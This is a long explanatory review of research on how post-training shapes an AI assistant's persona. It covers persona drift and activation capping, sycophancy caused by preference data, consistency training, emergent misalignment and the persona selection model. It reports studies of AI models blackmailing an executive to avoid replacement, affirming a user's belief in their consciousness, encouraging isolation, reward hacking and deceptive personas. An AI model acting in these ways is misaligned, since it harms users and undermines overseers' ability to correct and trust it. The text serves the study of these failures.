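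The high R² for position suggests that an assistant responds mostly to the user's latest message, so its persona can move quickly in either direction. However, the regression combined all four domains, so some of the predictive power may come from the subject of the whole conversation. For example, a message about a software bug indicates a coding conversation, and coding answers lie near the assistant end on average. Users also write their messages in response to the assistant's earlier answers, so the messages partly reflect those answers.

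The R² for change could be low even if the changes are not random, because the regression used only the latest message. If each position depended on the latest message, the change between two positions would depend on the latest two. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55. If the remaining variation is independent from turn to turn, the latest message would explain about 10% of the variation in the change, as Lu and colleagues found.

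A slow, constant decline would also be hard to predict from individual messages, so the regression alone can't rule out decay. In one case study, an opening prompt gave Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's position immediately fell. It then rose as the user asked ordinary practical questions, after which Qwen refused another harmful request in half of the repeated trials. One-way decay could not produce this recovery, though a single conversation does not show how common recovery is.

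In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes the assistants as drifting steadily in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Users may become more intimate or insistent with each turn, so the average over many conversations can decline smoothly even if each answer responds mostly to the latest message. The stability in coding conversations may also depend on the 15-turn limit, since *ContextEcho* (2026) treats persona drift in much longer coding-agent sessions as a problem to measure and reduce.

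### Drift and harmful answers

To test whether behaviour changes along with activations, Lu and colleagues assigned each of the 275 roles in an opening turn, then made a harmful request in the next. The models complied more often when their first answer was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models. They seldom complied when that answer was very close to the assistant end.

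These correlations mean that position explains only about 15 to 27% of the variation in compliance. The role also matters, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the assistant therefore makes harmful characters possible but doesn't determine which character appears.

The case studies involve harm that resembles sycophancy. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen went from hedging to encouraging the belief, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In others, Qwen and Llama supported distressed users' withdrawal from other people. Lu and colleagues' position measurements fell as these conversations worsened. The cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often it occurs.

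### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such drift by setting a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h at a layer according to this formula:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activations h on it, and τ is the chosen minimum for that projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 8, the smaller of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to the activations. This raises the projection to 5 and leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged.

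*The Assistant Axis* applied the cap to every token at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network. The evaluation used 1,100 prompts that assign a harmful role and then ask a related question. Without intervention, the paper's three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts. The paper reports that capping reduced this rate by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary gives a figure of roughly 50%. A 60% reduction from those starting rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful.

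Capping did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. In the case studies, the capped models still offered emotional support but also suggested contacting other people. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these kinds of tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new prompts.

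The intervention may also affect more answers than Anthropic implies when it describes most behaviour as untouched. Lu and colleagues report that the best minimum was close to the normal assistant's average position. If normal answers are spread evenly around that average, about half would fall below the minimum and receive a small push. The benchmarks did not include fiction or harmless role-play, where users might want the model to leave its usual persona.

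### How loosely post-training ties a model to its persona

Lu and colleagues provide evidence that the three assistants they studied have a recognisable default persona, which some kinds of conversation can displace. This does not establish their broader conclusion that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona, because the study did not run the same conversations with base models or intermediate checkpoints. Post-training may have made the persona much more stable than it was before.

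Some movement along the axis may also be appropriate. A reply to a grieving person should sound different from a code review, and a poet's voice is fitting when the user has asked for a poem. A persona could keep the same values while its position on the axis changes, and two characters at the same position can have opposite values.

The choice of models and users also limits the conclusion. All three models are open, smaller than the leading commercial systems and tested without reasoning, and a developer that trains for a stable character might get a different result. The users were played by a model. People checked that the simulated conversations looked natural, but real users may be less persistent than a model instructed to play a part. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the axis, a single straight line through the activations, probably misses part of the persona.

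The study also does not separate the effects of preference optimisation from those of SFT, since it examined only the finished assistants. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It found that SFT moved behaviour-related structures inside the network further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and that reinforcement learning after SFT largely stayed within the arrangement SFT had created. DPO may likewise change behaviour while preserving more of the existing structure. This suggests that SFT does more than the preference stage to establish the assistant persona, but distance from the base model does not measure stability. A small internal change during DPO could still make the persona much easier or harder to dislodge.

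## Training experiments that raise or lower sycophancy and variety

Capitulation rose during DPO in Olmo 3 and fell in Tülu 3, but comparing the released checkpoints can't explain why, because the two models differ in base model, SFT data, prompts and preference pairs. In a training experiment, researchers remove most of these differences by starting several copies of a model from one checkpoint, changing a single ingredient of the training and giving every copy the same test. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the results must come from that ingredient. However, the ingredient may have several properties, and the experiment may not show which of them matters.

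### Changing who writes the answers

Blank and colleagues applied this design to Olmo 3's preference data. They call the models that wrote the answers "teachers". In the automatically labelled half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The researchers started each run from the same SFT checkpoint and measured how often the trained model dropped a correct answer after an objection.

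| Training after SFT | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 32% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs | 35% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs | Less than half the rise from the full dataset |
| SFT on the preferred answers | Less than half the rise from DPO |

The reversed labels are the most informative control. Both runs used the same teachers and differed only in which teacher's answers were labeled as preferred, yet one run nearly tripled capitulation and the other almost eliminated it. Six other methods that learn from better and worse answers raised capitulation at least as much as DPO did, so the effect isn't specific to DPO.

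The mathematics of paired comparisons suggests why the contrast matters. Write C(y) for the probability that the preferred teacher gives answer y, and R(y) for the probability that the rejected teacher gives it. If a pair contains y and y′, the odds that y is the preferred answer are

[C(y)/R(y)] / [C(y′)/R(y′)]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score of an answer y is log[C(y)/R(y)], where C(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected teachers give that answer. Training therefore favours whatever the preferred teacher does more often than the rejected one, even if both do it rarely. If both teachers gave in to users equally often, training on their answers should not make the model more likely to give in, even if both were very sycophantic.

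Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. When the researchers replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen teachers, the capitulation rate rose to more than double its level after supervised fine-tuning.

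These experiments show that the choice of teachers can cause capitulation, but they are less conclusive about which property of the teachers is responsible. Larger models within a family usually capitulate more, so the log ratio also tracks differences in size and ability. Reversing the labels likewise trains a model to imitate a weaker teacher in every respect. The trained models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the test used factual multiple-choice questions, so social sycophancy may respond differently.

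### No flattery in the data

The preference pairs contained almost nothing resembling the behaviour that training on them produced. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and a text search found 11 in which the user made a factual correction. None of these 11 showed a model abandoning a correct answer. A judge model classified 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

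Under the covariance theorem, a reward fitted to such comparisons should usually reduce agreement with false claims. The model gave in to users more often anyway, so it must have generalised from ordinary answers to arguments with a user. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of generalisation because it analyses each prompt separately.

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce capitulation by filtering the preference data. They compared the change in the model's activations during DPO with the difference between the two answers in each pair, then removed the pairs that matched the change most closely. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce capitulation, although removing 30,000 with the same method had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Training on about 75,000 random Qwen pairs produced as much capitulation as training on the full dataset, which suggests that many examples each contribute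 a little to the effect.

Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. The first option requires testing the teachers, and the second requires a judgment on every pair. Neither guarantees a model that responds well to criticism. The test counted only changes from right to wrong, so the model that dropped 0.6% of its correct answers may have become less likely to change any answer, even a wrong one.

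### Training on general human preferences

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the effect of training on human judgments of general helpfulness and harmlessness. They used four base models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model on the preferred answers with SFT, then trained separate copies of it with either DPO or PPO-based RLHF.

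Accuracy on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions fell by an average of 25% relative to the base models. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, and they leaked 12% more private information from conversations. Toxicity hardly changed. The average rate at which the models failed to recognise immoral acts fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

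Li and colleagues suggest that stereotyping increased because the training made models more inclined to agree with users. A general habit of saying yes could explain both this increase and the apparent moral improvement. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement. The ethics test asked whether an act was immoral, and every act was, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. This habit can't explain the lower accuracy on TruthfulQA, which used multiple-choice questions.

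In Li and colleagues' experiment, SFT caused most of the changes in truthfulness and stereotyping. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, SFT on preferred answers had less effect than DPO, but their model had already been through SFT. Li and colleagues began with base models, which had much more to learn from the examples. They compared stages of training on one dataset, so their results don't show whether ordinary dialogue without human ratings would have had the same effect.

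Changing only a model's tone may also increase sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report that models affirmed users' false beliefs more often after being trained to write more warmly.

### Changing the reward or the examples

One early remedy added a penalty for sycophancy to the reward. CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, did this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues later derived a similar penalty in theory. Both penalties depend on a detector that may miss sycophancy or wrongly flag justified agreement.

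Wei and colleagues (2023) reduced sycophancy with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion gives no clue to the right answer. Later researchers found that this kind of fine-tuning tends to damage general ability, and developed "pinpoint tuning", which changes only the parts of the network they consider responsible for sycophancy. Both methods need questions with known answers.

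Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, train a model without known answers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule originally designed for surveys. The model writes a group of answers to the same true-or-false question while the user presses for one side. With each answer, it also predicts how the group will split. An answer earns a higher reward if it is more common than the group's predictions suggested.

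Suppose 12 of 16 answers are "false", and each came with a prediction that 60% would be "false". The information part of the reward for "false" is log(0.75/0.60), or about 0.22. For "true" it is log(0.25/0.40), or about −0.47. Reinforcement learning then makes "false" more likely, although no one has told the model which answer is correct. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions.

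In the main test, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Synthetic data and pinpoint tuning gave comparable results with considerably less compute. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that sycophantic answers receive lower rewards when the group is large enough, assuming that each answer behaves like a rational agent with its own private evidence. The reward reflects what the model has already learned, so it can't correct a misconception that most of the answers share.

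It is also unclear which part of the reward causes the improvement. Removing the prediction part eliminated the improvement, but a related scoring rule without predictions reproduced it. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers is responsible. The method as they apply it needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it is hard to use for social sycophancy in open-ended advice.

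Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training the model. Dubois and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask don't tell* that rephrasing the user's assertion as a neutral question reduces sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. For example, "I think Australia's capital is Sydney" would become "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" Removing the user's opinion could also remove any evidence the user gave for it, so a developer would have to make sure the rewrite keeps that evidence.

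### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by never changing its answers. To detect this, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model drops a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one without evidence (yielding) and how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note that supports the right one (updating). They used DPO to train four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples of resisting pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both.

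The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. A good result is negative for yielding and positive for updating.

| Questions | Yielding, pressure examples only | Updating, pressure examples only | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
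| Verification of claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure made it much less likely to accept evidence on two of the four question sets. On claim verification, updating fell by more than yielding did. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence removed most of this loss, but made the model yield more often on algebra. Across all four models and four question sets, joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 cases.

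Training that reduces sycophancy in a very sycophantic model may harm one that is already fairly robust. Qwen3 8B initially yielded in only 17% of cases on average, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more often on every set of questions. Ma and colleagues found similar trade-offs with SFT and activation steering. However, Llama 3.1 got better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence on obscure facts, even when its training included no examples of accepting evidence, so the trade-off is common but can sometimes be avoided.

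Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is hard to separate from the generally useful ability it misuses. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions. All four followed wrong answers from other sources as well as from the user, and did so more often when the source seemed reliable. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

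Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer barely changed how likely they were to adopt a user's mistake. This is evidence against the idea that a model agrees because it expects the user to approve. It is weaker evidence about how the behaviour arose, since training on human approval could have produced a habit of agreement that persists when the user won't see the answer.

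In another comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a reliable source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of these questions the model was initially wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5's resistance left some wrong answers uncorrected. Differences in how firmly the models hold their answers could explain this pattern.

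Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore also changed the instructions or activations within a single model. These changes made models less likely to accept claims from both the user and the reliable source, and the two drops were correlated (0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones). In open models, they also set a small number of weights that supported sycophancy to zero. The models largely kept their general abilities but became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues found that the neurons and attention heads behind yielding and updating overlapped substantially. Removing the overlap between the two steering directions improved selectivity modestly, and only in some models.

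### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training offers another way to separate an answer from the user's opinion. In Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), a developer takes a neutral prompt and records the model's own answer. The developer then adds a cue, such as the user's belief, and uses SFT to train the model to give the same answer as before. For a neutral prompt x₀, a recorded answer y and a set of altered prompts x, the loss is

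L = −Σ log π(y | x)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to repeat its recorded answer to a neutral prompt after a cue is added. For example, a neutral prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the altered prompt, the user says it is 14 and asks whether that's right. The model learns to give the same answer it gave to the neutral prompt. A variant called Activation Consistency Training (ACT) instead trains the model so that its internal activations on the two prompts match.

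Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) with activation consistency training (ACT). The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). BCT defended better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), while ACT caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests. Neither method requires people to write ideal answers by hand, and developers can generate fresh data from the current model.

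If the answer to the neutral prompt is wrong, the method makes the mistake harder to correct. The method also depends on the choice of cues, because a model should ignore an unsupported opinion but not a relevant document. A developer who treats both as cues to ignore would train the model to disregard evidence.

### Consistency training on models that are already sycophantic

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that the same methods can increase sycophancy. They trained a fault into seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied BCT, ACT or one of five other consistency methods. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned each model on conversations in which the user's answer to a divisor problem was always right and the assistant confirmed it. They then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers.

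Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. ACT reduced it in 10% of its runs and raised it by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised it by 10 points on average and reduced it in 35% of its 20 runs, although a split this uneven could easily arise by chance in that many runs. Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

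Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the starting model. An ordinary assistant usually answers the neutral prompt soundly, and training teaches it to give the same answer when the prompt contains a cue. Their models were already sycophantic, so the answers they recorded were often sycophantic too. This doesn't fully explain the results for BCT and ACT, because a neutral divisor problem includes no answer from the user to endorse. The models might have learned to praise or confirm regardless, but the overall rates don't establish this.

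The evidence is clearer for methods that select or revise a model's own answers. Training on the answers the model was most confident in raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and training on drafts it had been asked to improve raised sycophancy by 7.8. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most likely answers, without selection or revision. Sycophancy was almost unchanged, at −0.7 points, so self-training alone does not explain the increase. Selection by a public reward model also increased sycophancy.

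Post-training before the experiment seemed to protect the models from becoming more sycophantic. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no net effect in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani attribute the protection to RLHF, but the two versions also differ in SFT. They recommend reducing sycophancy before applying consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

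### Restoring variety during training

To restore variety, Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, a method they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL). Writing H(π) for the entropy of the trained model and H(π, π₀) for its cross-entropy with the starting model, they maximise

average reward + αH(π) − βH(π, π₀)

A larger α rewards a wider spread of answers, while β controls how strongly the training favours answers that were already likely. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With two possible answers, the optimum is

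π⋆(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

where p is the share of raters who prefer y. In the earlier example of a 60–40 preference, equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, ordinary training gives the majority answer a probability of 98%. Raising α alone to 0.2 reduces this to 88%, and α = 1 restores the 60–40 split.

This restores variety but reduces the influence of the starting model's judgment. Suppose that model assigns a good answer 1,000 times the probability of a garbled one, and the two have equal rewards. With β = 0.1, the good answer ends up only about 32 times as likely as the garbled one when α is 0.2, and only about twice as likely when α is 1. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high settings and that SPL worked best between ordinary training and full proportional representation.

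Researchers tested SPL by fine-tuning Mistral 7B Instruct on HH-RLHF. When asked for very short stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 added variety but also many non-words. SPL with α twice as large as β increased variety by a similar amount, with much less damage to the text.

The difference arises because ordinary temperature acts on each token. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one in a 100-token story rises from about 10% to 63%. SPL changes the probabilities of whole answers, and at its optimum they stay in the same order from most to least likely. It also improved accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model could make several attempts, and made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions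 more realistic. However, SPL requires a new training run, and nothing in its objective separates a valuable minority view from a rater's mistake.

More variety can also mean more sycophancy. For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, one that endorses a false claim and one that corrects it. If the starting model endorses the claim 1% of the time, the correction's reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1, ordinary training lowers the endorsement rate to under 0.01%. With the SPL objective, the rate is about 0.8% when α is 0.2 and 28% when α is 1. A developer might therefore want a large α for stories and a small one for factual questions.

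Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias, needs no training. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, instead of asking for one answer repeatedly. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, while a request for five with their probabilities prompts the model to describe a range. The model has to write more text, and an application that shows only one reply must choose among the answers. The method is also limited to alternatives the model can still produce, and Dierking and colleagues' experiments suggest that one-sided training can weaken that ability.

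## Training a character on purpose, and what kind of character results

Companies also use post-training to give a model a whole character, with a chosen personality, manner and values. This is called character training, and it uses the same tools as the sycophancy experiments, including preference pairs. Some argue, however, that preference judgments cannot produce a coherent character.

### The argument for fragmentation

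The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, so nobody checks whether a single character could have given all the preferred answers.
2. Raters disagree with one another, and the same rater may judge differently from day to day.
3. The reward therefore mixes several standards of what makes a good answer.
4. A model trained on mixed standards will have no coherent character.

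The premises are mostly sound for ordinary RLHF. A rater who wants a candid assistant in the long run may still prefer the more agreeable of two replies today. Raters also disagree with each other, and InstructGPT's agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. Disagreement among raters matters less when one AI model judges every pair by the same written principles.

A single model trained on a mixed reward can still behave uniformly, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm reply and 40% a dry one, whatever the prompt. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β = 0.1, then by the earlier 60–40 arithmetic the optimal model is warm 98% of the time on every topic. Careless ratings weaken this effect but don't reverse it. If each rater picks the reply they like less one time in five, the measured preference falls to 56%, and the optimal model is still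 warm 92% of the time.

Disagreement among raters makes a model's character inconsistent only under narrower conditions. If raters split evenly between two manners, both get the same reward, so the model keeps its original mixture of the two and its manner varies from sample to sample. If the majority preference changes with the prompt, the model's manner changes with it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer caution on medical questions and 60% prefer bluntness on programming questions, the optimal model is almost always cautious about medicine and almost always blunt about programming.

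Even that can be coherent, since a sensible person may be careful about drug doses and blunt about software. The problem is more serious when the majority favours whichever side the user has taken, because the model's stated opinions then change from user to user while its manner stays the same.

### A character with too little written into it

In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) traces the problem to the sparse description of the assistant. Developers had base models play an AI assistant before any such assistant existed, and gave them little more to work with than "helpful, honest and harmless". The models filled in the rest, partly from what people had written about AI.

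A commenter on *the void* compares this to co-writing a story about an alien called a xyzzy. The writer knows the xyzzy's planet and climate, but not its favourite video game or how it reacts to teasing, so they invent something and build on it. On this account, a model's behaviour would be least predictable where its developers specified least, and published stories and worries about AI would influence the character of later models.

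In a reply to comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist suggests giving models a fuller character by making character training the main or only stage, instead of adding it to separate training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Refusals should then follow from the character, so a user who knows the character could predict them. Another commenter suggests that Anthropic's models may already benefit from this approach, because a consistent evaluator checks each answer against a detailed description during training.

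Evan Hubinger of Anthropic objects that post-training outweighs the influence of pretraining text. He imagines a model with one good persona and one bad one. Discussion of AI risk in the pretraining text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. If post-training then favours the good persona by 20 bits, a factor of about a million, the earlier shift hardly matters.

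The reply is that many characters would behave well throughout training, including some that would behave badly elsewhere. Training can't separate characters that earn the same rewards. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum supports this reply, since answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. If two characters give the same answers to every training prompt, the pretraining text still influences which one appears on an unfamiliar prompt.

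Some experimental evidence supports the reply. When Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly, the post-trained assistant behaved worse. Increasing the share that described good behaviour made it behave better. Post-training therefore does not always erase the influence of such text, but deliberately enriched data may have a much larger effect than ordinary online discussion.

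*Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) raises a different objection, that people also speak as characters they have chosen. Improvising actors do this openly, and many people change their manner of speech with the company. An unspecified starting point therefore need not prevent a stable self. One reply is that hunger, fatigue and loneliness persist through every role a person plays and limit which roles can last. A language model has no obvious equivalent, so its training would have to supply the stability.

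### Post-training as the selection of a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

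Inconsistent preferences could produce a consistent persona. If the preferred answers agree with socialists and libertarians alike, the character most likely to have written all of them is someone eager to please. Such a character would keep the same manner across conversations while changing its opinions to suit the user. If the ratings contradict each other in ways that fit no single character, the model could instead learn several, and the prompt would affect which one appears.

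Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely, suggests that a model's traits are linked. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. If a model's behaviours were independent habits, training on insecure code alone should have affected little else.

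A small calculation illustrates how Marks and colleagues explain the result. Suppose a reader thinks an unknown programmer has a 98% chance of being competent and ethical, a 1% chance of being malicious and a 1% chance of being careless. When asked for ordinary code, an ethical programmer inserts a security hole 0.1% of the time, a malicious one 50% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. After seeing one such hole, the reader should raise the chance that the programmer is malicious to 63% and lower the chance that the programmer is ethical to 12%. If the customer had asked for insecure code, and all three kinds of programmer were equally likely to supply it, the reader would learn nothing about the programmer.

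Experiments with "inoculation prompting" support the second part of this reasoning. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer made the model broadly misaligned. The calculation is still only an analogy. Marks and colleagues themselves think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a possible mechanism inside GPT-4o. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, they identified a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening or weakening it made misaligned behaviour more or less common, so the fine-tuning apparently drew on a type of character the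 model could already represent.

These findings show that traits are linked, but not that a persona is stable. A character whose traits shift together under narrow training is coherent but also fragile. Betley and colleagues also noted that their fine-tuned models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. They trained with SFT, so their result does not establish that preference pairs have equally broad effects. Blank and colleagues increased capitulation using ordinary preference pairs, which shows that the effects of such pairs can generalise too, but not that a change of persona caused the increase.

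### What the selected character may leave out

The persona selection model can seem too flexible to refute, because any behaviour that no plausible character would show could be explained as a failed portrayal of one. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the statement was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model was trying to portray a knowledgeable character but badly combined conflicting expectations about that character.

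The best reply is that the theory makes predictions that experiments could disprove. For example, a developer might train an assistant to keep its system prompt private either by falsely saying that it has none or by saying that it can't disclose the contents. Both responses keep the contents private, but the theory predicts that only training on the false denial would make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

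A deeper objection is that the Assistant may not account for all of a model's behaviour. Post-training might align the Assistant while something else in the network pursues other goals, a possibility often illustrated by an alien called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues compare this with the opposite view, that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They don't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

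They also describe an intermediate possibility that bears on consistency. In their example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, Bob's ignorance is sincere, but the system as a whole is deceptive. Preference judgments compare only the answers, so they reward both solutions equally.

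One experiment suggests that post-training also affects the text a model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message to continue, in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model gave a probability of 88% to the result that selected the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across variants of the test, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Either the Assistant's preferences affect other text, or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

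Research that Marks and colleagues cite also found some features specific to post-trained models, although these made up less than 1% of the total in one comparison. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to leave more room for behaviour that doesn't come from a persona. But they argue that reusing characters from pretraining is the easiest way for a network to learn conversational behaviour, and they say the theory seemed to predict behaviour no worse in 2025 as post-training grew.

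### Contradictory demands about the user

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) argues that contradictory training signals affect a model's attitude to its users. The title refers to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*, in which conflicting orders explain why the computer HAL 9000 killed its crew. RLHF rewards a model for satisfying users, while safety training teaches it to treat innocent-looking requests as possible attacks. Hryszko predicts that the model will be sycophantic in ordinary conditions and coercive under threat, but less coercive when the prompt describes a trusting relationship.

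To test this, he gave four models the role of Alex, an AI that manages a company's email. The messages revealed that the chief executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace Alex. One version of the system prompt added neutral facts about the company, one described 18 months of trusted collaboration, and one described colleagues' doubts about AI. He ran 200 trials of each model with each version. The table gives the share of trials in which the model used blackmail or other coercion.

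| Model | Neutral | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Gemini showed a significant effect, and contrary to the prediction, describing distrust did not make it more coercive. Hryszko replies that the other models' private reasoning also changed. In Claude Opus 4, the share of trials with reasoning about leverage or bargaining fell from 80% to 40% under the trusting prompt. In GPT-4o, it rose from 20% to 54% under the distrustful prompt. But Grok-4's reasoning became less deceptive under both prompts, which fits the theory poorly.

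In a second experiment, the trusting prompt lowered Gemini's rate of coercion by 22 percentage points when the model had a private scratchpad and by 7.4 points when it didn't. Hryszko infers that the model needs space to process the relationship before it can respond differently. But chance could explain the difference of about 15 points between the two reductions. With 100 trials per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points.

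The larger problem is that the experiment varied prompts, not training. Telling a model that colleagues value it might imply that it is safe from replacement, which would reduce coercion even if its training contained no contradiction. The model might also play a loyal colleague, as the persona selection model would predict. Hryszko acknowledges that simpler explanations remain viable and proposes varying the proportion of adversarial examples in training, which would be a much stronger test.

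A coherent character can also be both helpful and willing to refuse. A good friend, for example, will help with many things but not with a crime. Hryszko accepts this example but argues that the conflict arises with ambiguous requests, where training against disguised attacks can make a model suspicious of harmless users. This is a plausible source of unnecessary refusals, but the link from such suspicion to blackmail remains speculative.

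### Writing a character and training it

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training. They trained 11 characters, including humorous, poetic, sycophantic and malicious ones, into each of three small instruction-tuned models from Meta, Alibaba and Google.

The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, the model to be trained, answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then trained the student on these preference pairs using DPO with β at 0.1, treating the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's own as rejected.

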